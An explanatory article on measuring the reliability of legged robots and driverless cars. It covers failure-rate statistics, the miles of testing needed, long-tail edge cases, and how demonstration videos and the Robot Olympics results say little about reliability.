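# How reliable legged robots and self-driving cars are when rare edge cases count

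## Capability, reliability and edge cases

Legged robots and self-driving cars find their own way through places that people built for themselves, such as stairs, factory floors, city streets and freeways. Engineers have worked on both for decades, and by 2026 both were doing paid work. Showing that these machines can do a task takes different evidence from showing how reliably they do it. A film of a robot climbing a staircase shows that it climbed that staircase once. Calculating its failure rate requires counting its falls and dividing by the number of staircases it tried.

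Two roboticists at Amazon, which buys robots, have contrasted impressive demonstrations with reliable operation. In November 2025, humanoid robots awed visitors to Web Summit, a technology fair in Lisbon, and the organizer cited breakdancing robots from the Chinese maker Unitree as a sign that Western dominance in technology was fading. Barfield (2025), in *Amazon robotics lead casts doubt on eye-catching humanoids*, quotes Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, dismissing the display as "technology for technology's sake". Six months later, at a robotics meeting in Boston, Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics talked about errors per million items. Money Today (2026), a Korean business daily, described the same shift in focus across the meeting, from how agile humanoids are to how steadily robots can run in factories and warehouses.

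### The basic terms

Capability is what a system has done at least once under some conditions. Reliability is how often it does its task without failure over a stated amount of use in stated conditions. This definition of reliability follows Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. According to the entry's notes, the amount of use can be time, operating cycles or distance, always with the unit given, and the conditions include the environment, the stress on the machine and its maintenance. "99 percent reliable" therefore has no definite meaning without a unit and conditions.

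A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of miles, hours or attempts over which the failures were counted. When exposure is measured in attempts, the usual figure is the success rate, the share of all attempts that met a criterion the testers set in advance. Testers who leave out attempts they regard as false starts, or who decide afterwards that a stumble was good enough, get a higher number.

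When exposure is measured in hours, the usual figure is the mean time between failures, which is operating hours divided by the number of failures. For legged robots, the failure is often a fall. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of how the US military tests its equipment, describes the customary estimate this way, with hours and failures pooled over every unit tested. If four robots walk for 50 hours each and fall four times in total, the mean time between falls is 50 hours. If falls come at a constant rate, the chance of walking *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/50), which is about 85 percent for an eight-hour shift and only 37 percent for 50 hours, so the mean does not guarantee 50 hours without a fall. Pooling can also hide wear. A hundred robots that walk for one hour each supply as many hours as one robot that walks for a hundred, but only the longer test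 will reveal a joint that works loose after 60 hours.

A system's operating domain is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When a company adds snow, freeways or a new city, the failure rate measured in the old domain is at best a guess about the new one.

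An edge case is a situation that is rare in normal use and that the system may handle wrongly. The long tail is the very large set of edge cases that are each rare but together make up a considerable share of what happens. As a hypothetical example, if there were 10,000 kinds of edge case and a car met each kind once every ten million miles, it would meet some edge case every thousand miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would meet a thousand edge cases weekly, but its engineers would see any particular kind only about once every ten weeks. Fixing that kind would resolve one in 10,000 of the edge cases the fleet meets.

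Road works are one example. Work zones are common, but the cones, barrels, closed lanes and detours differ at every site. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) call them a persistent failure mode of commercial driving systems. They turned dashcam videos of 2,201 work-zone drives in 17 US cities into simulated scenes, then used them to test planners, the software that chooses a car's path. The simulator gave each planner the positions of all surrounding objects, so its errors could not come from poor perception. Planners that had only learned from ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. The best planner, which combined learning with hand-written safety rules, scored 57.5. The human drivers' recorded paths scored above 90 in every scene, but only because the researchers excluded scenes where they scored lower. These were research planners, so the scores do not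 measure the performance of any commercial car, but they show how far performance can drop between ordinary driving and one kind of edge case.

### How small failure rates add up

If a task has 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole task to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 950 tries. For 99 percent, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

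That result depends heavily on the steps failing independently. If all the failures had one common cause, such as low sun blinding a camera, they would occur in the same attempts, and the task as a whole could succeed as often as 99 percent of the time. A robot that detects a failed step and gets one independent second try fails that step once in 10,000 times, which also brings the 100-step task back up to 99 percent. Reliability therefore depends greatly on whether the robot can try again, which is usually possible after a missed grasp but not after a fall down a flight of stairs.

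Rare failures also add up across a fleet. Money Today reported Parness's example of a warehouse that ships a million items a day, where a one-in-a-million error becomes a daily event. The rate is one error a day on average, but if the errors are independent, about 37 percent of days have none and about 26 percent have two or more. The chance of completing a hundred steps without failure is also about 37 percent when each step has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, because both cases have one expected failure.

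Parness also said that a 90 percent success rate is meaningless to anyone who wants to deploy hundreds of robots, and that such users need 99 percent or more. The effect of a 99 percent rate depends on what it measures. His warehouse would still make 10,000 errors a day if the rate applied to each item. If it applied to each robot per shift, a fleet of 300 would have three robots in trouble each shift, which a small repair crew might manage. Alberto Rodriguez, who has led the development of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, said at the same meeting that every robot will be a headache for a company that builds hundreds of thousands of them before they are reliable enough.

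### Legged robots and self-driving cars

Most legged robots in commercial use today have four legs. They have mainly been used for inspection and monitoring, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, a review by Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026). ANYbotics' ANYmal has worked on offshore oil and gas platforms, and Boston Dynamics' Spot has worked in mines and energy facilities, including nuclear ones. A newer boom in humanoids began in 2022, with factories and warehouses as the first target markets. Agility Robotics already deploys humanoids in warehouses as a service, according to *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* by Corpuz and Bogle (2026), who work for the company.

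The number of legs affects a robot's reliability. A humanoid has to keep balancing to stay up, whereas a robot with more legs has more ways to recover from a stumble but needs more coordination. Frey and colleagues judge that current robots navigate flat ground reliably and cross rough ground increasingly well. They give no failure rate, and they list situations that simulators still cannot reproduce, such as feet getting tangled in vegetation and ground giving way. They also regard formal safety verification, a mathematical guarantee that a controller will stay within safe limits, as an open problem.

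With either kind of robot, a fall and a failed task are separate events. An inspection robot may fall, get up and still collect all its readings. Another may stay upright but wait at a closed gate until its battery runs out. A developer who reports only falls will leave out the second robot's failed task, and one who reports only completed missions will leave out the first robot's fall, which could have hurt someone.

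For cars, the main division is between driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, and driverless operation, where nobody on board is driving. SAE International sorts systems into six levels, starting at Level 0, which has no sustained automation. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while a human driver supervises. A Level 3 system does all the driving in its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures without relying on a person, but still only within a limited domain. A Level 5 system has no such limit. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tells consumers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, so the driverless cars on American roads are fleet vehicles in restricted areas.

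SAE International assigns a driving automation level by the role a system's designers built it to perform, however well it does so, and a Level 4 car that drives poorly is therefore still Level 4.

### What counts as a failure

What counts as a failure depends on whether a driver is supervising the system. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that result from its design limits, because the supervising driver is there to catch them. If a Level 2 car drifts toward the wrong lane and its driver corrects it, the drift may not count as a failure under this definition. A driverless car has no driver to correct the same drift. The crash record of an assistance system therefore reflects the combined performance of driver and system, and does not directly show how the system would perform alone.

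Nor do the failures of robots and cars lie on one scale, as a rough comparison shows.

| Event | Machine | Usual cost | Suitable exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | Both | Delay, a blocked aisle or lane | Missions or miles |
| Failed task | Mostly robots | Work left undone | Attempts |
| Fall | Legged robots | Damage to the robot, sometimes injury to a bystander | Operating hours |
| Traffic violation | Cars | Often nothing, occasionally a crash | Miles, or encounters with the rule in question |
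| Fatal crash | Cars | A death | Many millions of miles |

Adding these counts together would require deciding how many blocked lanes equal one death, and there is no engineering basis for that decision. Improving one count can also worsen another. A car tuned to stop in uncertain situations will block more lanes but may hit fewer people, and a robot that walks more slowly may fall less but finish fewer rounds. Failure rates also depend on the unit of exposure. A car that mishandles stopped school buses may break the law very rarely per mile driven but very often per stopped school bus encountered.

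Stopping is the obvious response when a robot meets a situation it can't handle, and it works for a wheeled warehouse cart, which stands still when its power is cut. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, reports that dynamically stable machines such as humanoids collapse without power, and that the firms deploying them must for now bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a safety standard that is still a committee draft, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft allows that four-legged robots can belong to this class, although they have a wider base and less far to fall.

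A car does not tip over when it stops, but where it stops matters. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state to which a system brings the car when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, a Level 4 car may stop in its lane. That may be tolerable on a quiet campus road, but on a freeway the traffic behind arrives at high speed, and in the standard's freeway example the car leaves the active lanes before it stops. To do that, it has to keep steering, braking and watching other traffic while part of it is broken, perhaps using a backup computer or a second power supply, so the fallback has its own failure rate.

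Evidence about these rates comes from very different sources. Statistical theory shows how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim that failures are rare. Videos of successes show that a machine can do a task, while repeated trials and competitions also include failed attempts. Engineers can use simulation to search for edge cases that might take years to encounter in real operation. Logs from working robots record what breaks over months of use. Crash records allow a comparison between human drivers and driverless fleets, especially that of the robotaxi company Waymo, which has driven enough miles to make the comparison useful. Intervention counts show how much help the machines still get from people. Recalls and official investigations, including those of 2025 and 2026, trace individual rare failures to their causes.

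## How much failure-free running proves

A robot that climbs a staircase ten times without falling has a measured failure rate of zero. Its true failure rate may be well above zero, because a robot that falls occasionally will sometimes climb ten times in a row without falling. The ten climbs can still rule out the highest failure rates, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### The rule of three

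Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt fails. Assume that *p* stays the same throughout the test and that the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. A single attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

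(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *p* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one failure during the test would have been more than 95 percent.

After ten clean climbs, the exact upper bound on the robot's failure rate is 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, so its true success rate could be as low as 74 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, a little too high because the number of climbs is small.) After 300 clean climbs, the bound is just under 1 percent. A claim of 99.9 percent success needs about 3,000 clean climbs.

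The 95 percent figure describes the method, not the chance that this particular robot is better than the bound. That chance also depends on what the testers knew about the robot beforehand. The testers must also fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. A robot that falls once in 100 climbs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a fall. A team that runs ten such series has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one series without a fall that it could publish.

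The same rule applies to hours of operation. If falls come at a constant rate, showing a mean time between falls of at least 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a fall. Ten robots walking around the clock could do that in under two weeks, so testing a legged robot's reliability directly is practical for many jobs.

### When some attempts fail

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning to tests that include failures. If *k* of *n* attempts fail, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur 2.5 percent of the time.

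If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the confidence interval for its true success rate is 55 to 99.7 percent. The interval narrows to 82 to 95 percent for 90 successes in 100 attempts, and to 88 to 92 percent for 900 in 1,000. All three robots succeeded in 90 percent of their attempts, but the one tested only 10 times might fail almost half the time.

A test can still pass after a failure if the plan allows for it, but each failure increases the number of attempts needed. Supporting the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent, with the same one-sided 95 percent confidence as before, takes 299 attempts with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two.

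### Why driving takes so many miles

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to cars by treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet, now Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

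A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. The chance would be 22 percent for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74 percent for one with a tenth of it.

Real fleets will have failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a fleet's failure rate to within 20 percent, and to show that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate. At the mileage in the last row of their results below, a fleet whose failure rate really is that much lower would have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it.

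| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

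Detecting a modest safety improvement takes billions of miles because the number of deaths varies by chance. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would cause about 43. The typical random variation in a count of 43 is its square root, about 6.6. To pass a test at 95 percent confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times that variation, or about 11 deaths, which is the difference between 54 and 43. But the fleet's actual count will be above 43 about half the time, and the test will then miss a real improvement. Raising the chance of detecting the improvement from 50 to 80 percent increases the required distance from 5 to 11 billion miles. For a fleet only 5 percent safer than people, an 80 percent chance requires 215 billion miles.

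The human benchmark has risen since then. Early estimates for 2024 put US road deaths at 39,345, or 1.20 per 100 million miles, up from 1.09 in 2013. At the newer rate, the zero-death test takes about 250 million miles, and showing a 20 percent improvement takes about 10.3 billion. Kalra and Paddock had warned that the human rate keeps changing, though they had in mind its long fall from 1.73 in 1994. They also treated that rate as exactly known, which makes their mileage totals too low, especially for injuries and crashes, many of which go unreported.

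Waymo has driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. That is roughly the distance the zero-death test requires and more than every figure in the injury and crash columns, but only about a fortieth of the 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE International, compares RAND's estimate with two from industry. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to show a 99.9 percent improvement, and Volvo estimated 5 billion for 50 percent. The paper criticizes all three for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for RAND's 20 percent example, because dozens of deaths are enough for the bell curve to be accurate, but it matters a great deal for very safe fleets. For a fleet with 90 percent fewer deaths than human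 drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 70 million miles, yet their zero-death bound shows that 70 million miles without any deaths would not be enough. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles, with at most one death.

### Rare failures of many kinds

Measuring a failure rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. If engineers make a car ten times safer, they need ten times as many miles to collect those 96. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem the "curse of rarity" in 2024. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) that relying on accumulated miles alone is impractical even in simulation, so engineers use accelerated testing to make dangerous events more frequent.

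The curse of rarity would apply even if every failure had the same cause. The long tail adds to the difficulty because fixing one failure may do nothing to prevent the next. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagined two cars that each complete a billion miles of testing and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

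The first car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs about once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs about once in 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing also reveals about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the testers discover only about 1 percent of the 100,000. Fixing everything they found lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

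The two cars fail at the same rate before the repairs, so we need to look at how often each kind of failure repeats to tell how much the repairs will help. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If we remove one event from the log, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once. The share of one-off events therefore estimates how often an event will be new to a log of that size. The estimate would be close to zero for Koopman's first car and about 99 percent for his second.

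Real logs are likely to fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a fleet has 200 dangerous surprises in a million miles. Ten kinds occur ten times each, 20 kinds occur twice each, and 60 kinds occur once. The engineers then fix all 90 kinds perfectly. The Good–Turing estimate of the remaining risk is the 60 kinds seen once divided by the 200 surprises, or about 30 percent of the original risk. The next million miles should bring about 60 surprises, all of kinds not seen before. The average distance between surprises roughly triples, from 5,000 miles to about 16,700, which is much less than one might expect from a fleet with no known faults.

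The estimate depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds. Almost no failure will look new if they group all junction collisions together, but almost every failure will if they treat each combination of weather, road and traffic as different. The sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind only if one repair would prevent both. The example also assumes that repairs work, but Koopman warns in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a system on an edge case may not fix the problem.

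That essay also explains why there could be so many kinds of edge case. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but a car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. A hundred ordinary features can form 161,700 different groups of three. Most will be harmless, but nobody can test them all on the road.

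Nobody has shown how long the tail of driving hazards is. On a 2018 slide, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the statistical term for a long tail. In his abstract for *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says that if the tail is heavy, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. A car would then also need to recognize that it had met a surprise and stay safe without knowing what it was.

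Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that one simple formula, a shifted power law, fits the rare extremes of both human and automated driving. This is some evidence for heavy tails, because extreme behavior becomes rarer much more slowly under a power law than under a bell curve. But the result concerns how far driving strays from the usual. It does not settle how many kinds of edge case exist, because a car could stray far in only a few kinds of situation.

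Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand, and they argue that testing should cover ordinary driving as well as edge cases. This counts against the idea that most crashes involve something visibly strange. It is weaker evidence against Koopman's argument, because an ordinary-looking scene can still be a combination that the system handles wrongly, and because most crashes are minor, so the figure may be a poor guide to the fatal ones.

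### What the calculations assume

Three hundred staircase climbs without a fall support a 99 percent success rate only if the climbs are independent trials. If a robot climbs ten staircases 30 times each, and whether it falls depends only on the staircase, the test amounts to ten trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent. The same applies to a fleet that drives the same few streets every day. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, state the corresponding assumptions for road tests: failures happen one at a time, they are independent of each other, and their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven.

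The software also has to stay the same. Strictly, each update restarts the count, because a different program drove the earlier miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have to run one version for more than five years to reach 275 million miles, and its engineers couldn't fix known faults during that time. In practice, most updates change only part of a system, so the old miles keep some value, but estimating how much requires a judgment about the update that can't be derived from the mileage.

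A change of operating domain can raise the failure rate even when the car stays the same. A car that fails once per million miles in dry weather and ten times per million in rain would average 1.9 failures per million miles in a city where 10 percent of its miles are wet, and 4.6 in a city where 40 percent are.

These assumptions rarely hold in full. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts this but still finds the calculation useful as a best-case check. If a company's miles would be too few even if its software and the roads never changed, they are too few in reality.

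### Earlier results on life-critical software

Software engineers faced the same limit long before developers of driverless cars did. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their 1990 work responded to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

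NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none. They examined reliability growth models, which project future failure rates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and concluded that these models could not remove the need for excessive testing. They also examined fault-tolerant designs in which separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, both will fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same hard inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates by experiment would itself take far too much testing. The same difficulty arises when a carmaker multiplies the failure rates of two sensors that both work badly in fog.

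In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* considered combining several kinds of evidence, including tests, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They found that the combination could support stronger claims than any one kind alone, but could not justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

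Matching human drivers is a much easier target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the rate of one in a billion hours. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sets a stricter standard than human driving, about one failure in 100 million hours. He considers this impossible with current AI components but doesn't measure how far short they fall. For less extreme targets, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who rely on compliance with a standard instead may miss chances to reduce risk.

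### Two ways to shorten the test

The rule of three uses only the test record. Engineers normally know more, from design reviews, simulation and earlier versions, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the miles driven. Suppose a new car's death rate must be either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. If the two are equally likely at first, about 142 million miles without a death raise the probability of the safer case to 95 percent. If earlier evidence already makes the safer case 90 percent likely, about 36 million miles are enough.

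The saving of more than 100 million miles comes entirely from the starting figure of 90 percent, so it depends on whether the earlier evidence justifies that figure. Tests in a simulator that omits the same edge cases the designers missed would justify a much lower one. When there is almost no prior knowledge and every failure rate seems equally plausible, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has only an even chance of running another *t* hours without one.

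Testing also takes fewer miles if it counts less severe events, because they are more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on the safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving, and that about a million crash-free miles would be enough to match human drivers. The RAND table gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. In the same thread, Thomas (2016) added that the cars must drive in the same range of conditions as human drivers, and meet them as often.

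Bishop's shortcut also relies on a stable ratio between crashes and deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a driverless car avoided most low-speed bumps but still failed badly in a few rare high-speed situations, its low crash rate would make it look safer than it is. Counting injuries is a compromise, since they are about 70 times as common as deaths and closer to them in severity than most crashes are.

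ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any part malfunctioning, includes an example that limits a still less severe event, needless braking by an automatic emergency braking system. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example requires needless braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The limit is strict in that most needless braking causes no collision. But emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so the system may do less good than the comparison assumes, which makes the limit lenient in that respect. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed many proposals for shortening road tests, with funding from the car-parts maker Continental. They found substantial gaps in all of them and none that can fully replace driving on real roads.

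### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each added nine, such as going from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9 percent, cuts failures tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, argued in a 2025 interview that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines" in which each further nine takes about the same amount of work. This is a hypothesis drawn from experience, and whether it holds depends on how the frequencies of rare edge cases are distributed.

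If engineers fix the most common kind of failure first and work downward, the effort needed depends on how quickly the remaining kinds become rarer. If each kind is 10 percent less frequent than the one before, every 22 fixes remove nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so the march of nines holds, with each nine of reliability taking 22 fixes. If instead the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as frequent as the first, and the hundredth is a ten-thousandth as frequent, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last. Each nine could then take the same effort only if the effort per fix fell tenfold at each step, or if single repairs, such as better training across the board, fixed many kinds at once. The LessWrong post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* is more pessimistic, arguing that step-by-step improvement cannot deal with long tails at all.

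By the rule of three, each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many failure-free attempts to demonstrate as the one before. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work can therefore apply only to improving the system.

A developer could test whether each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of engineering work by plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale against the engineering hours spent. A straight line would support this hypothesis, and a curve that flattened out would count against it. The definition of failure and the operating domain would have to stay the same throughout, because a company can lower its measured failure rate tenfold by dropping the hardest streets. Each point would also need about 96 failures for a precision of 20 percent, so the last point in a series spanning three further nines would need a thousand times as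 much operating time or mileage as the first. Counting how many failures at each stage were of a new kind would help explain the line's shape.

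## What a success video shows

Companies usually introduce a new robot with a video of it succeeding, and viewers normally don't learn how many attempts it made or how many failed. How much the video reveals about reliability depends on how many attempts the company needed to get the footage it wanted.

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and its makers film *n* attempts and publish the best one. The chance that they get at least one success is

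1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A robot that works one time in ten has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. If each attempt takes two minutes and putting the objects back takes one, filming all 30 takes an hour and a half. A robot that works one time in a hundred needs about 300 attempts, or 15 hours, for a 95 percent chance of a usable clip. In general, a robot that succeeds with probability *p* needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three with success and failure exchanged.

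A robot that works 999 times in 1,000 would also almost always produce a successful clip in thirty attempts, so the clip hardly helps a viewer tell the good robot from the bad one. A single attempt announced in advance would help much more, because the good robot is about ten times as likely to succeed. Compilations of robots falling over hardly help either, because the people who make them leave out the successes.

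A genuine clip shows that the robot can do the task. Its motors were strong enough, its sensors picked up enough, and its controller, whether a program or a person, could produce the right movements at least once. One success refutes a claim that the task is impossible for that kind of machine.

Long unbroken clips also give some evidence of reliability. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes the humanoid maker Figure on a four-minute autonomous task made up of 61 actions. A robot that got each action right 90 percent of the time, with no retries, would complete all 61 about once in 600 attempts, and few companies would film for that long. At 95 percent per action, it would succeed about once in 23 attempts, which a company could film in an afternoon. One unbroken take is therefore decent evidence that the robot does better than 90 percent per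 action, but poor evidence that it does better than 95.

### The Robot Olympics

In December 2025, the startup Physical Intelligence published videos of robots doing household tasks, along with the robots' success rate on those tasks. Its robots are arms, some fixed in place and some on a mobile base, so the results are about handling objects, not walking.

The roboticist Benjie Holson had set the tasks that September in a blog post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He was disappointed by a robot sports competition in Beijing and thought people would rather have robots that do chores. His 15 tasks fell into five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal. Holson chose tasks just beyond what robots could do through learning from demonstration, the method behind most recent successes. A person steers the robot through a task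 hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The robots he had seen had limited control of their fingers and no sense of touch, and he guessed they were precise to within one to three centimeters.

To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously and taking at most ten times as long as Holson had. The first robot to succeed won. Holson set no minimum success rate, so his medals rewarded capability rather than reliability.

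About three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that the company's robots had completed gold-medal tasks in three events and silver-medal tasks in the other two. The company had further trained its existing general model on each task, using under nine hours of recordings for most of them. Two gold tasks were physically impossible for the robots because their gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. The team did peel an orange with a tool but did not count it. In the key task, Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the company's robot picked its key up from the table.

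Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credited the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, but the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) counted 10. The company's post describes 10 successes plus the orange, which probably explains the difference.

The average success rate was 52 percent. At that rate, the company would have had about a 95 percent chance of filming at least one success in four attempts. If each chore had the average rate and failures were independent, a household would see three chores in a row all succeed only about 14 percent of the time. The average may also hide large differences between tasks, since five tasks at 94 percent and five at 10 percent would give the same figure.

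Physical Intelligence also reported task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished attempts and averaged 72 percent. If a success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42 percent of the way on average, so many of them evidently broke down well before the end.

For comparison, the company trained a standard vision-language model on the same tasks. This baseline had previously learned from images and text but not from robots. It never succeeded and averaged 9 percent progress. The comparison is good evidence that earlier training on robot data helped, and a highlight video of the better system could not have provided that evidence. Physical Intelligence described its trained systems as "often not consistent" and said that it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate. The 52 percent therefore came from a quick project, and more work on any one task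 might have improved it considerably.

Holson told Scientific American that the speed was "wild". He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He had also believed that spreading peanut butter required force sensing and that using a key required a hand with many fingers, but Physical Intelligence did both tasks with cameras and simple pincers. The videos were enough to disprove those two beliefs, whatever the success rate. He shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

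In the same interview, he named reliability and safety as the biggest remaining bottleneck. He said the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Waymo had cars on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, gives a rule of thumb for this delay in the slides for *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025). He estimates that getting from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9 percent reliability takes ten or more years of steady improvement, and that each further nine takes ten more years. Going from 52 to 99.9 percent means cutting failures by a factor of 480. Karpathy's march of nines assumes a constant amount of work per nine, whereas Brooks assumes a constant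 amount of time, which more money or better methods might shorten. Brooks bases his rule on a long career rather than a measurement, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some jobs.

Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, in the second part of *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some readers had complained that the robots in the first round waved a sponge about without really cleaning, so one new task is to wipe up a ketchup spill without leaving residue. By late summer, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. A robot may have completed one of the tasks left unsolved in the first round. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports a claim by the Chinese company Xingdong Era that its robot peeled an orange by hand and beat Physical Intelligence's times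 on three tasks. The claim covers speed and the amount of training data, but not how often the robot succeeds.

### What editing and staging can hide

Retakes are common, even when a person does the task. Holson demonstrated his tasks himself, and his video of putting a fitted sheet on a bed is the second take because he twice started with the wrong corner in the first.

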